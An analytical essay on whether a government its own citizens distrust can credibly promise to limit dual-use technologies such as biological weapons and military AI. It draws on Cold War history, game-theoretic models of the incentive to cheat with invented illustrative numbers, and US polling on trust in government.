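# Whether a government distrusted at home can credibly promise to limit a dual-use technology

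## What is promised, who must believe it and what low trust means

A dual-use technology is one with both civilian and military uses. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and a laboratory that grows a pathogen to make a vaccine can grow more of it for a weapon. An AI model that writes software can also be used to look for ways to break into it. Governments sometimes promise one another not to pursue the military uses of such a technology. Rivals already find these promises hard to believe, because the civilian work continues and the skills remain. Distrust of the government among its own people adds a further difficulty.

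In February 2026, for example, the US Defense Department was pressing Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, to accept unrestricted military use of them. Anthropic refused because it feared mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without a human in ultimate control. *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* (Ford, 2026) quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as replying that the military had no interest in either, but that no company would dictate the military's terms. The department was saying it did not want the two uses while keeping its freedom to choose them. Most Americans did not trust the federal government to use AI surveillance tools without abusing them. In a poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, 9% trusted it a great deal, 17% a fair amount and 35% not at all. China did not sound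 reassured either. On 11 March its defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, included "the unrestricted application of AI by the military" among choices that risked losing control of the technology, according to Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* (2026).

Both reactions should be discounted somewhat. The 2,200 adults polled were asked about surveillance tools in general, not Parnell's statement, and the sponsor, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had taken a side. Its announcement of the results, *Three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance, autonomous weapons* (2026), mentions that one of the group's vice-presidents had just joined a call for Congress to investigate the department's treatment of Anthropic. Jiang was speaking for effect, and a spokesman's warning is poor evidence of what Chinese planners think in private. TRT World's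 *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* also quotes him as saying that weapon systems "must be put under human control", which is close to what Parnell had said. The two rival governments professed much the same limit, but neither statement included anything the other side could check.

### The terms, and an older promise

Parnell was professing restraint, which means not building, testing or using something that a state could. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean a decision by the United States not to threaten another country's survival even if AI gave it the means. The wider sense suits arms control better, since states also give up building and testing.

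An American promise from the Cold War went much further than Parnell's. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and in February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. No treaty yet required either step. James Leonard, who led the American delegation in the talks that produced the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, later explained the reasoning to the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies (*Intelligence Activities*, 1976). He said that the Defense Department had itself recommended giving up the weapons, and that Nixon had accepted that the country was safer without them whether or not others gave them up.

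Toxins are dual-use. Nixon's order, for example, covered a shellfish poison that medical schools also wanted for research. Leonard reads the convention as letting a state keep only as much of a toxin as peaceful purposes justify, so whether a stock is legal depends on its size and purpose.

A credible commitment is a promise that others expect a state to keep, either because keeping it will still suit the state or because breaking it will be hard. Nixon's promise to give up biological weapons should have been credible, since his own Defense Department wanted to get rid of them and American and foreign journalists watched the government destroy them. Yet *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Soviet weapons scientists had to attend briefings at which the KGB told them that the American programme was still running and that the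 Soviet Union had to match it.

In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four through former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. Such a visit is monitoring, which means collecting information about what another state is doing. Verification is the later judgement of whether that state is keeping its agreement. Petrovsky complained that the tour had been superficial. Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, noted that the conversion had hardly begun and wondered whether the visitors still suspected secret weapons work. Seeing the building could not settle the matter, because an empty laboratory is no evidence about laboratories elsewhere.

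Breakout time is how long a state would need to obtain the forbidden capability once it decided to break the agreement. Richard Helms, a former director of the CIA, told the Church Committee that shellfish toxin was very hard to obtain because somebody had to gather the shellfish and then extract the poison, which was even harder. Replacing a destroyed stock would therefore take a long time, but a state that had kept a few grams would need almost none. Senator Charles Mathias thought that any society able to brew beer could make a biological weapon, so for such weapons in general, breakout time may be short even for a state that has destroyed its stock.

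An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers for breaking a public promise. In an example from Patell and Guest, an American president vows to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, then breaks the vow. Voters might punish the president, and foreign governments might stop accepting American assurances. A private promise between diplomats carries much less of this risk, because few people would know if it were broken.

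### Whose belief counts

Trust in government is citizens' belief that their own government will usually do what is right. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) reports that 17% of Americans trusted Washington always or most of the time in September 2025, including only 2% who answered "always". The total was one of the lowest since pollsters first asked the question in 1958. The question doesn't mention treaties or weapons, so someone who thinks Washington wastes taxes and someone who thinks it hides germ laboratories can give the same answer.

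Trust between states is one government's belief that another will keep its word, and it need not follow public opinion in the country making the promise. In 1970, as the United States was preparing to destroy its biological arsenal, 54% of Americans gave one of the two trusting answers, about three times the recent share. Yet the Soviet leadership decided on a new biological weapons programme at about that time.

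People sometimes believe a foreign government's accusation against their own. YouGov (2022) found in March 2022 that roughly a quarter of Americans thought it probably or definitely true that their government was funding biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, a claim the Russian government was promoting. The United States did support laboratories there, but both it and Ukraine said the purpose was to prevent the production of such weapons. YouGov linked the belief to people's views of Russia and Ukraine and to the media they follow, so it does not directly measure distrust of the American government.

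Four groups have to believe a promise of restraint, or at least act as if they did. The most obvious is the rival government, which will decide whether to hold back in return. But people within that government do not all see the same evidence. Zilinskas infers that the heads of Soviet intelligence, who had the raw reports, must have known that the American biological weapons programme was over, while the officers and officials below them heard otherwise. Americans may have made this worse. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a history of the Soviet programme which suggests that US intelligence spread false stories of continuing American weapons work, and that communist leaders believed them.

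Voters can punish a government for breaking its word, and they can also turn against the agreement itself. Legislators and the opposition have more direct powers. They can withhold ratification, the formal domestic approval that binds a state to a treaty, and the opposition may be the next government. In the Anthropic dispute, Ford reported, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the Pentagon's conduct showed the need for Congress to enact "strong, binding" rules on AI in national security. His call for legislation suggests that he did not think the Pentagon's word was sufficient.

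Finally, officials and firms have to carry out the promise. In 1975 the CIA found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a little-used vault, five years after Nixon had ordered the government to destroy such toxins. Helms and his deputy for operations testified to the Church Committee that they had passed the order on by word of mouth. Senator Robert Morgan understood Nathan Gordon, the CIA chemist at the centre of the affair, to have testified the day before that he would have obeyed an order from the director but never received one. The convention had bound the United States only since that March, so for most of the five years keeping the toxins broke a presidential order and a public promise, but not the treaty.

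Companies hold much of the capability in AI, and a rival may not distinguish between them and their government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program beat the best human players at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. A government's promise then covers the conduct of firms that it does not own and may be quarrelling with.

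### Three answers

On one view, whether a rival should believe a government's promise depends on whether the government's own citizens trust it. A public promise creates audience costs only if people at home would notice a breach, accept that it happened and punish the leader for it. Where citizens already assume that their government lies, another lie does it little harm, and a rival who can see this has no reason to take the promise seriously. There is some experimental support for the mechanism. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that audience costs can make a state's assurances credible. But they doubt how widely this applies, because American voters may not want to punish a leader for deceiving an adversary, particularly if the deception seems to have benefited the United States. If so, the argument is much weaker, because even a trusted government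 would have had little to fear from its voters.

Others would say that domestic trust hardly matters, because interests and verification decide whether a promise is credible. A rival asks what the state would gain by cheating and whether anyone would catch it. The formal version of that calculation weighs expected gains and punishments, not public opinion. The biological case fits this view well. Most Americans trusted their government in 1970, but that did not help Nixon's promise in Moscow. The Soviet leadership had its own reasons to go ahead with biological weapons. According to Zilinskas, the military habitually copied American technology, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov saw that he could get money for modern biology by offering a weapon. Leonard said that the United States had joined the convention knowing that it could not find out what others were doing. It could accept this because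 it had already judged itself better off without the weapons. He told the Church Committee that how much certainty a state needs depends on how much an undetected violation would harm it.

With advanced AI that cost could be very large, and compliance is harder to check. Patell and Guest argue that a rival would have to be satisfied that the AI systems it knows about cannot or will not do what is forbidden, and that no other such systems exist. Ruling out other systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country. Domestic trust may matter again here, because inspectors would need access to private data centres, and companies and legislators who suspect their own government may refuse it.

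Distrust may instead help, because suspicious citizens watch their government, leak what they learn and press for legal limits, all of which make secret cheating harder. The CIA's toxin came to light in roughly this way. An officer with no direct part in the project told his superiors about it, the agency searched its own storerooms, and senators then publicly questioned the people responsible. Foreign inspectors would have been unlikely to find the 11 grams of toxin in a CIA vault. Leonard expected other governments to ask for more proof of American compliance, but he did not think the discovery would deter them from further agreements, because they would see that the country's leaders had not meant to cheat.

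Polls in 2026 also showed public support for outside limits. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 67% of 1,976 adults polled on 25 February, during the Anthropic dispute, said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how others use their products, even if the government disagrees. In the March poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 73% wanted military policy to require human approval before an AI-powered system could kill. A rival might take some comfort from these views if they could bind the government.

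But the toxin story is weaker support than it looks. The officer came forward because the CIA's director, William Colby, had repeatedly told staff to report questionable past activities, and even then the disclosure took five years. Disclosure took longer in the Soviet Union, which ran a vastly larger programme in breach of the convention. The first defector from that programme did not reach the West until 1989, seventeen years after Moscow had signed. But the two countries differed in much more than how far their citizens trusted them. The United States had a Senate committee that could summon the CIA to a public hearing, and the Soviet Union had no equivalent. Trust in Washington had fallen to 36% by the end of 1974, a few months before the officer spoke up. That is consistent with distrust bringing secrets out, but also with a run of exposed secrets having lowered trust.

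## Working out how strong the incentive to cheat is

A rival that does not trust a government can still believe its promise if the government would not benefit from breaking it. The incentive to cheat is what a state expects to gain by secretly breaking an agreement, minus what it expects to lose through the attempt and any punishment. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) modelled this calculation mathematically for two hostile states to explain why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons when arms races are so expensive for both sides. They think fear of secret cheating is only part of the explanation, because a state that wanted to prove its good behaviour could let inspectors in.

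### One state may arm, the other watches

The two states have a dispute, over territory for instance, and deal with each other period after period. At the start of each period, the watching state can either offer its rival a peaceful division of whatever is in dispute or take costly action against it, by invading, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces. If the rival accepts an offer, it then decides whether to pay for a secret weapons effort. If the effort succeeds, everyone finds out, because a newly armed state wants the other side to know. If it fails, the rival can try again next period, and the watching state may or may not learn of the attempt.

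Without a deal, the watching state offers as little as its rival will accept. The rival would get better offers if it had the weapon, so it tries to build one. The watching state then either accepts the buildup or pays for a war or an arms race. A deal would spare both states the expense. The rival promises not to arm, and in return the watching state makes more generous offers, which stop if it catches the rival cheating.

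Suppose first that there are no inspections and the watching state relies on its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is possible if, and only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | How much a gain next period counts compared with the same gain now |
| λ | The chance that one period of secret effort produces the weapon |
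| τ | The chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded |
| k | What one period of secret effort costs |
| W | What the arming state could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon |
| V | What it could expect if the deal collapsed before it had the weapon |
| S | The surplus: what the two states together save by keeping the deal |

Here, the incentive to cheat means the right side minus the left. The right side is the temptation, which is the prize, W − V, multiplied by the chance of winning it and discounted for delay, minus the cost of trying. The left side is the expected punishment. A state that cheats loses its reward if the effort succeeds, because success reveals the cheating, or if the effort fails and the watching state detects it. The reward cannot be larger than S, because the watching state would then do better to let the deal collapse.

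If the watching state's own intelligence is too poor for this, the arming state can open its facilities to inspectors, which raises τ. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible, no matter how tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, the rival could respond to arming at least as well as if there had never been a deal.

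Inspectors usually learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit meant to show that a base holds no forbidden missiles can also show how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance may also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected state. A second requirement is therefore that access must not improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict so much that it would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes the secret is itself a weakness, as in 1932, when the British Admiralty objected to inspections because some stocks of war material had fallen to a level that was tolerable only while other countries did not know about it.

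### An illustration with invented numbers

Coe and Vaynman do not assign numbers to their symbols. The figures below illustrate how the condition works and do not describe any real country.

Suppose the dispute is worth 1 per period to the two states together and δ is 0.9, so all present and future periods are worth 10 in total. If the deal collapses, the watching state can expect 8 from the conflict and the arming state 1. The conflict destroys the remaining 1, which is the surplus, S. The weapon would raise the arming state's expected payoff from 1 to 5, a prize of 4.

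A secret effort costs 0.1 and has a 10% chance of success. That chance at the prize is worth 0.36 after discounting, so the temptation to cheat is 0.26. By cheating, the arming state risks a reward worth 0.9 after the same discounting. The expected loss matches the temptation if the chance of exposure in each period is about 29%. Success accounts for 10 percentage points of this, since a successful effort is always exposed. The watching state must detect about 21% of the efforts that have not yet succeeded to make up the rest.

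With a prize of 6, the watching state needs about a 43% chance of detecting cheating. If the prize stays at 4 but cheating works faster, with the chance of success per period doubling to 20%, the state needs about a 61% chance of detecting it.

Now suppose the arming state doubts that its reward will arrive. The watching state's government may have promised to lift sanctions that only its legislature can lift, and the legislature may not believe anything the government says about the agreement. If this doubt cuts the usable surplus from 1 to 0.6, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating for a prize of 6 rises from 43% to about 79%. If the surplus falls below about 0.49, even certain detection would not deter cheating, because the cheat would have too little to lose.

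In this example the distrusted government monitors the other state, and its weakness at home makes that state more likely to cheat. Distrust of the arming government could instead make cheating less likely, if suspicious officials leaked and so raised τ.

The figures also show that a bigger prize makes the two requirements harder to meet together. It requires closer inspection, but it also reduces how much the inspectors' findings can safely raise the value of conflict to the watching state. That value is 8 before any inspection. The security requirement holds as long as access raises it to no more than about 8.7 with a prize of 4, or about 8.5 with a prize of 6.

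Coe and Vaynman treat each state as a single actor, and in their model the watching state delivers the reward because it benefits from doing so. The model does not include voters, legislators or firms, so the cut from 1 to 0.6 and its connection with distrust at home are additions to it. Coe and Vaynman might well dispute them. They argue that domestic politics obstructs arms control only because intrusive inspection is usually dangerous, and that if it were safe, each side could give the other's hawks all the assurance they wanted. That is plausible for hawks who fear being cheated, but less convincing for a legislature that objects to giving the reward, since perfect inspection abroad would not change its vote.

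They also assume that the watching state never gets a false alarm. They say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a high rate would make deals harder to sustain, because a state could be punished despite keeping its word.

Historical evidence supports the model well on some points. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections. These ships took years to build, mostly in the open, so λ was low and τ was high. The same governments failed to agree on limits for aircraft. Factories that made commercial planes could quickly switch to military ones, and outsiders could not easily tell which kind they were making. Inspections might have solved the problem, as they had in Germany after the First World War, but Britain feared what they would expose.

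The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine, which include the Cold War and the dispute over Iraq's weapons, account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. These were large cases, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and the 40% figure doesn't measure how much spending a safer form of inspection would have prevented.

### Why the incentives are unequal

In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, and their main results still hold. But real rivals are rarely equally tempted to cheat.

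A state that is ahead in AI may see little reason to sign an agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that governments' incentives could depend sensitively on the gap between the leading AI power and the next. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of tamper-resistant processors that would enforce rules on AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) offer a simple way to work out the incentive to cheat. They set the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and the value of losing an AI race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. A state gains by cheating if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the cheat's chance of winning, is more than 1.

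Aarne and Petrie take 1.5 and 10% as reasonable figures for the value of winning and the risk of catastrophe. Cheating would then make sense only for a state with a better than 74% chance of winning. A state with a strong lead might have such a chance without cheating. On these figures, a state with an 80% chance would not join an agreement, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it. Aarne and Petrie think such a state could still find joining worthwhile, but it would do so only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%.

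The laggard, with a 20% chance, values the race at only 0.27, so it has a good deal to gain from an agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that it could offer the leader concessions, but the leader would have to believe that the laggard would deliver them, which is the same difficulty as with the doubtful reward. Aarne and Petrie also concede that their model overstates the benefit of agreements in some cases. It counts defeat by a human rival and a catastrophe that destroys both as equally bad, though a government would surely prefer defeat. This makes racing look worse than it is, particularly when catastrophe is unlikely.

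Once both states have signed, the follower may become the more worrying party, since it can use the leader's pause to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower learns partly by copying the leader and partly from its own research. As it approaches the paused leader's level, it has less left to copy, so catching up takes 12 months rather than six. The leader therefore has 12 months to discover a secret programme and restart its own.

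A moderate chance of detection can be enough to deter the follower. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 from complying, 3.2 from a secret advance that nobody answers in time, and 1.0 if its rival catches it and both go back to racing. A 32% chance of discovery within the 12 months makes cheating no better than complying. But at that detection rate, a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that wanted protection from a reckless rival, as well as a rational one, would need much better monitoring.

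The follower's breakout time also shortens during the pause, because both countries keep acquiring computing power. A secret programme that began after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would take 5.7 months. The watching country has less and less time in which to achieve the same 32% chance of discovery, so it has to monitor more intensively. In Gan's example, after about 19 months, enough monitoring would cost more than either country gains from the pause. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

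These dates depend on a scenario, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control. Gan counts the money and effort spent on monitoring but leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might carry away. Coe and Vaynman do nearly the opposite, treating the budget for inspectors as negligible and the loss of secrets as the real problem. An actual agreement would involve both the expense of inspections and the risk to secrets.

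The problem of quick breakout predates AI. Coe and Vaynman expect a state with advanced nuclear skills to need closer monitoring than a beginner, because its secret weapons programme would probably succeed sooner. They also argue that a ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a ceiling of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs would change the balance of power far more if the rival had none.

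How long the advantage lasts can matter as much as how soon it comes. In the invented example, a prize of 4 is the same as a gain of 0.4 in every period for ever. If the gain ended after five periods, it would be worth only about 1.6, and a 10% chance at it would be worth about 0.15 after discounting. To get that chance, the cheat loses 0.1 in effort. It also runs a 10% chance of losing its reward, because success would reveal the cheating, and that is an expected loss of 0.09. The losses total 0.19, more than the chance at the prize is worth, so the deal would hold even with no detection.

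In a similar case from Gan's scenario, a follower that advanced secretly from the first day of a three-year pause could overtake the waiting leader. The leader would still be first to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 40, because the follower would have nobody left to copy and its own research would run at about an eighth of the leader's speed. The follower therefore has a real incentive to cheat if it could use a temporary lead to win something permanent, but hardly any if all that matters is who finishes first.

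When a country's newspapers report freely and private firms run the relevant sites, a rival can learn a lot without inspectors, and inspectors have fewer secrets to come across. A closed state needs more inspection but also has more to fear from it. Some of that fear may concern enemies at home, as it did for Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq. During the Cold War, the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage to the Soviet Union, so it favoured inspections, while Moscow resisted them.

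A government can be open even if its citizens distrust it. Most Americans do not trust Washington, but foreign governments can still read American newspapers and follow congressional hearings. Rivals have much less information about a distrusted government in a closed society.

### Promising not to use a decisive lead

All these calculations assume that somebody can still punish a cheat, but a large enough lead in AI might remove the threat of punishment. Patell and Guest consider the extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage, which would let a country get its way in every important matter and keep that position indefinitely. They ask whether the United States, before it had such an advantage, could credibly promise restraint, which they define narrowly as keeping the technology but not using it to threaten another country's survival. The United States would make the promise out of self-interest,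 because a nuclear-armed rival that expected to be at America's mercy might attack first.

Two problems recur in their analysis. Power shifts, so a penalty that looks severe today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Intentions also change, because leaders leave office and those who stay may want different things once domination is within reach.

A government gives up nothing by offering private assurances, so Patell and Guest look for signals that require a sacrifice. One is tying hands, in which a government arranges to suffer a penalty only if it breaks its word. The public vow described earlier, with its audience costs, is the standard example. In their formal model, the method works when the penalty is at least as large as the gain an aggressive government would expect from domination. The vow need not reveal what the government wants, because an aggressive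 government may make it too, but a large enough penalty would still restrain that government.

Other countries normally punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the offender, but a dominant United States might not need those dealings, so an effective penalty is hard to find. Patell and Guest suggest strengthening the domestic penalty by giving Congress more say over the use of force. The wording would need care. A bill introduced in 2014 counted a combat operation as a significant armed conflict only if it involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled attack might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours, in which case that definition would not cover it.

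Sunk costs are costs that a government pays immediately, whatever it does afterwards. Mobilising troops is partly a sunk cost, and in an ordinary crisis it can show that a government is serious. Sunk costs are a poor way to show restraint, because a government that secretly hopes to dominate its rivals has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid an early war, so it will pay at least as much to look harmless. Patell and Guest prove that, in their model, any sunk cost high enough to discourage the aggressive government would also discourage the restrained one. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a base abroad, fall due later but are also a poor way to show restraint, because the government pays them whether or not it keeps its promise.

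Reducible costs are more promising. A government bears them in advance and gets something back if it behaves as promised. For example, the United States might place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This would avoid a weakness of ordinary escrow, in which a government could wait to get its deposit back and then attack. But nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be, and a United States strong enough to crush its rivals might be strong enough to take the chips back, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. Patell and Guest also mention depositing prized historical artefacts, on the grounds that AI could not make them more plentiful.

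They also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which would make the forbidden act very difficult or impossible instead of just less attractive. Developers might build AI systems that lacked the dangerous abilities, or that refused to use them for domination even when their operators asked. Such guarantees would reassure a rival the most, but they are also the least practical. Developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably. A system that obeyed the rule might help build a successor that did not, or make an ordinary scientific discovery that somebody else turned into a weapon. Blocking every such route could mean giving up much of the useful research.

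A rival must also consider whether intentions will change. Suppose it believes that today's American government is restrained but might turn aggressive before gaining the advantage. In the model, the rival holds back from war only if the probability of that change is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, that probability can be at most 10%. This is a demanding standard for a democracy that may change its government every four years.

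The threshold matters most when the promise rests on good intentions. Patell and Guest's tying-hands model implies that a penalty big enough to stop an aggressive government would also stop a restrained one that had turned aggressive. The penalty would fail only if the new leaders valued domination more than it was designed to offset, or found a way to avoid it. A distrusted government therefore has a strong reason to put more effort into penalties that will outlast it than into persuading foreigners of its sincerity.

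Patell and Guest think no available measure would fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. They still see hope because rivals will probably be sure of neither. A foreign government may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get it, or that it would last. In that case the promise only has to lower the perceived danger enough to make war look like the worse choice, and several weak measures together might do that. But some measures could backfire, because a rival may take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that the weapons are nearly ready.

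The gain from cheating may also be smaller than the extreme case assumes. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that advanced AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. A country that can destroy some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. If missile defences improved greatly, the country could smuggle bombs in as traffickers smuggle drugs. An attacker trying to disarm it completely would have to get an enormous number of things right in an operation it could never fully rehearse.

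If Fearon is right, the gain from breaking a promise of restraint is limited, and penalties of a size governments might accept could outweigh it. His argument applies better to conquest and coercion over vital interests than to lesser advantages, and he does not claim that AI would leave military power unchanged. The rival also has to accept his argument. According to another chapter in the same volume, AI could shift the strategic balance within weeks or months, and a state that believed its deterrent was about to fail might strike on incomplete information.

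## Finding out whose distrust matters

A penalty for breaking a promise works only if somebody imposes it, and some of the penalties a government might accept rely on its own citizens and politicians to do so. A rival judging the promise therefore wants to know what those people think of the government. Opinion polls, which are plentiful in the United States, are the obvious place to start, but a single national figure is a poor guide to whether a promise will hold.

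### What the American polls measure

The September 2025 poll, in which 17% of Americans trusted Washington always or most of the time, is the last in a series that Bell traces back to 1958. Trust was 73% that year and peaked at 77% in 1964. It fell during the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, reaching 36% at the end of 1974 and about a quarter by 1980. It partly recovered in the mid-1980s, fell again, and rose sharply after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. It has not exceeded 29% in any poll in the series since 2009.

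In polls by CBS and the *New York Times*, trust in the federal government rose from 31% in January 2001 to 55% in late October. National solidarity probably contributed more to that rise than any new evidence that Washington kept its word, so a higher figure may not mean that more people believe the government's promises. Results also differ between pollsters. In October 2008 CBS and the *Times* found 17%, while the National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, found 31%. A change of a few points between polls by different organisations therefore means very little.

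Trust within each party has also changed far more than the national figure. Between the polls of May 2024 and September 2025, a period in which Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the total fell only from 22% to 17%. Among Democrats, trust fell from 35% to 9%, their lowest on record, while among Republicans it rose from 11% to 26%. Since the 1970s, supporters of the president's party have consistently trusted the government more than their opponents have. The gap was smaller in 1964, when 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans gave a trusting answer.

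This swing may matter more than the average for a promise that has to last decades. Many of the people who trust the government when it signs will stop trusting it after the White House next changes party, and some of their opponents will start. A treaty that needs votes from both parties in the Senate also needs the support of politicians whose voters distrust whoever negotiated it. Even with a president from their own party, about three-quarters of Republicans did not give a trusting answer about the government in September 2025.

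A differently worded survey gives a higher figure. Partnership for Public Service's *Trust in government remains low* (2025) reports that 33% of Americans trusted the federal government, 47% did not and 13% were neutral. The Partnership, a non-profit, surveyed 800 adults in spring 2025. The survey's categories leave out how often people trust the government, which probably explains part of the gap. Someone who trusts Washington about half the time wouldn't choose "most of the time" but might well say yes if simply asked whether they trust it.

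The two sets of polls even moved in opposite directions, so someone could cite a respectable poll to claim either that American trust is rising or that it is falling. The Partnership's figure rose from 23% in 2024 to 33% a year later, while the figure in Bell's series fell from 22% to 17%. In both, Republicans became more trusting and Democrats less so. But the Republican rise was much bigger in the Partnership's poll, from 10% to 42%, and outweighed the Democratic fall.

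Narrower questions are more useful. In the same survey, 49% said they trusted civil servants and 23% said they did not. This is somewhat reassuring because civil servants would have to carry out a promise of restraint, but most respondents were probably not thinking of weapons scientists or intelligence officers. Two-thirds called the federal government corrupt and 51% agreed that it kept them safe, so at least 18% believed both. These people might support the government in building a weapon while doubting what it said about it.

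### Where people may not say what they think

Americans run very little risk by telling a pollster that they distrust the federal government. In an authoritarian state, people may fear that the authorities will learn their answers, so they may report more trust than they feel. Researchers use list experiments to estimate how much people overstate their trust.

In a list experiment, researchers divide people at random into two groups. The first group sees, say, three harmless statements, and the second sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the central government". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to reveal a view on any particular one. Because the groups were chosen at random, the second group's average minus the first's estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement.

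Suppose people in the first group agree with 1.6 statements on average and people in the second with 2.2. The difference of 0.6 implies that about 60% trust the government. If 85% of a third group say they do when an interviewer asks them directly, fear or politeness has probably added about 25 percentage points.

The method is much less precise than a direct question. With 1,000 people in each group and unrelated answers to the different statements, the margin of error would be about eight points either way, compared with about two for the direct question. The method also does not protect everybody. A person who says he agrees with none of the four statements reveals that he does not trust the government, so someone frightened enough may still claim to agree with one.

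Political pressure may distort answers about other subjects too. *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2019) reports a survey experiment on climate agreements in which some of 3,000 Chinese respondents saw information about China's rising coal consumption. When the researchers checked, most had not correctly understood that it had risen. The researchers suspect that the political climate was responsible, but mention that people may instead have noticed a small dip in 2011–12 and overlooked the general increase.

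A foreign government that sees high trust figures from a closed state therefore cannot conclude that a domestic audience would punish the leader for breaking a promise. Low figures would be easier to believe, since people have little reason to invent distrust that might get them into trouble. Inflated figures still suggest that a rival should expect less help from citizens in detecting cheating, because people who dare not tell a pollster what they think are unlikely to leak evidence of a secret weapons programme.

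### Whether trust at home raises support for cooperation

Distrust could also weaken a promise by making people oppose the agreement itself. The best evidence concerns foreign aid, where, as with restraint, people at home bear the burden and foreigners appear to get most of the benefit. Macdonald (2025), in *Trust in government and American public opinion toward foreign aid*, argues that when people see no obvious gain for themselves in such a policy, they judge it by whether they trust the government to run it.

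Macdonald used the National Election Study for 1996, 2000, 2004 and 2008. He measured trust with the standard question and three others on whether a few big interests run the government, how much tax money it wastes and how many of its people are crooked. He combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 1, on which the average American scored 0.35.

With other characteristics held constant, the predicted chance that someone wanted to cut foreign aid fell from 63% at the bottom of the scale to 31% at the top. The chance of wanting more aid rose from 5% to 20%. But few people are at either extreme. Moving from 0.25 to 0.50, which covers fairly ordinary opinion, reduced support for cuts only from 55% to 47%. The relationship was stronger among isolationists, who would rather their country stayed out of world affairs. Isolationists are also the people a government would find hardest to persuade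 to support an agreement with a rival.

These figures alone do not prove that distrust causes opposition to aid, because people who dislike aid might trust the government less for funding it. Macdonald tested this using people the National Election Study had interviewed twice, in 1994 and 1996 or in 2002 and 2004. Their trust at the first interview predicted their view of aid at the second, even after accounting for their initial view of aid, which hardly predicted their later trust.

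He then analysed data on 2,328 people whom another academic survey had interviewed three times between 2006 and 2014. He compared each person's answers over time, which removed the influence of upbringing and anything else about them that stayed the same. Moving from the bottom to the top of the trust scale was still associated with a drop of about 15 percentage points, from 73% to 58%, in the chance of saying the country spends too much on aid. For the more realistic move from 0.25 to 0.50, the drop was about four points.

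This evidence is strong for an observational study, but Macdonald acknowledges that it is not experimental. Something that changed over those years, such as the president, could have altered both a person's trust and their view of aid. Party differences may also explain part of the gap in one of his more striking comparisons. In 2022, 51% of Americans who trusted the federal government to handle the nation's problems favoured sending arms to Ukraine, against 32% of those who did not. A Democrat was president at the time, and in Bell's series 29% of Democrats trusted Washington that May, compared with 9% of Republicans.

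Distrust of the government at home also seems to go with distrust of other countries. Brewer, Gross and colleagues (2004), in *International Trust and Public Opinion About World Affairs*, surveyed Americans, some of them twice, and found that they held stable and mostly pessimistic views about whether the United States could trust other nations. Trust in their own government influenced those views, as did trust in other people, party and age. Americans who distrusted other nations tended to differ from the rest on whether to take part in world affairs, how threatening particular countries were and whether to attack Iraq. A government that its citizens distrust may therefore have to persuade them both that it will run the agreement honestly and that the rival will keep it.

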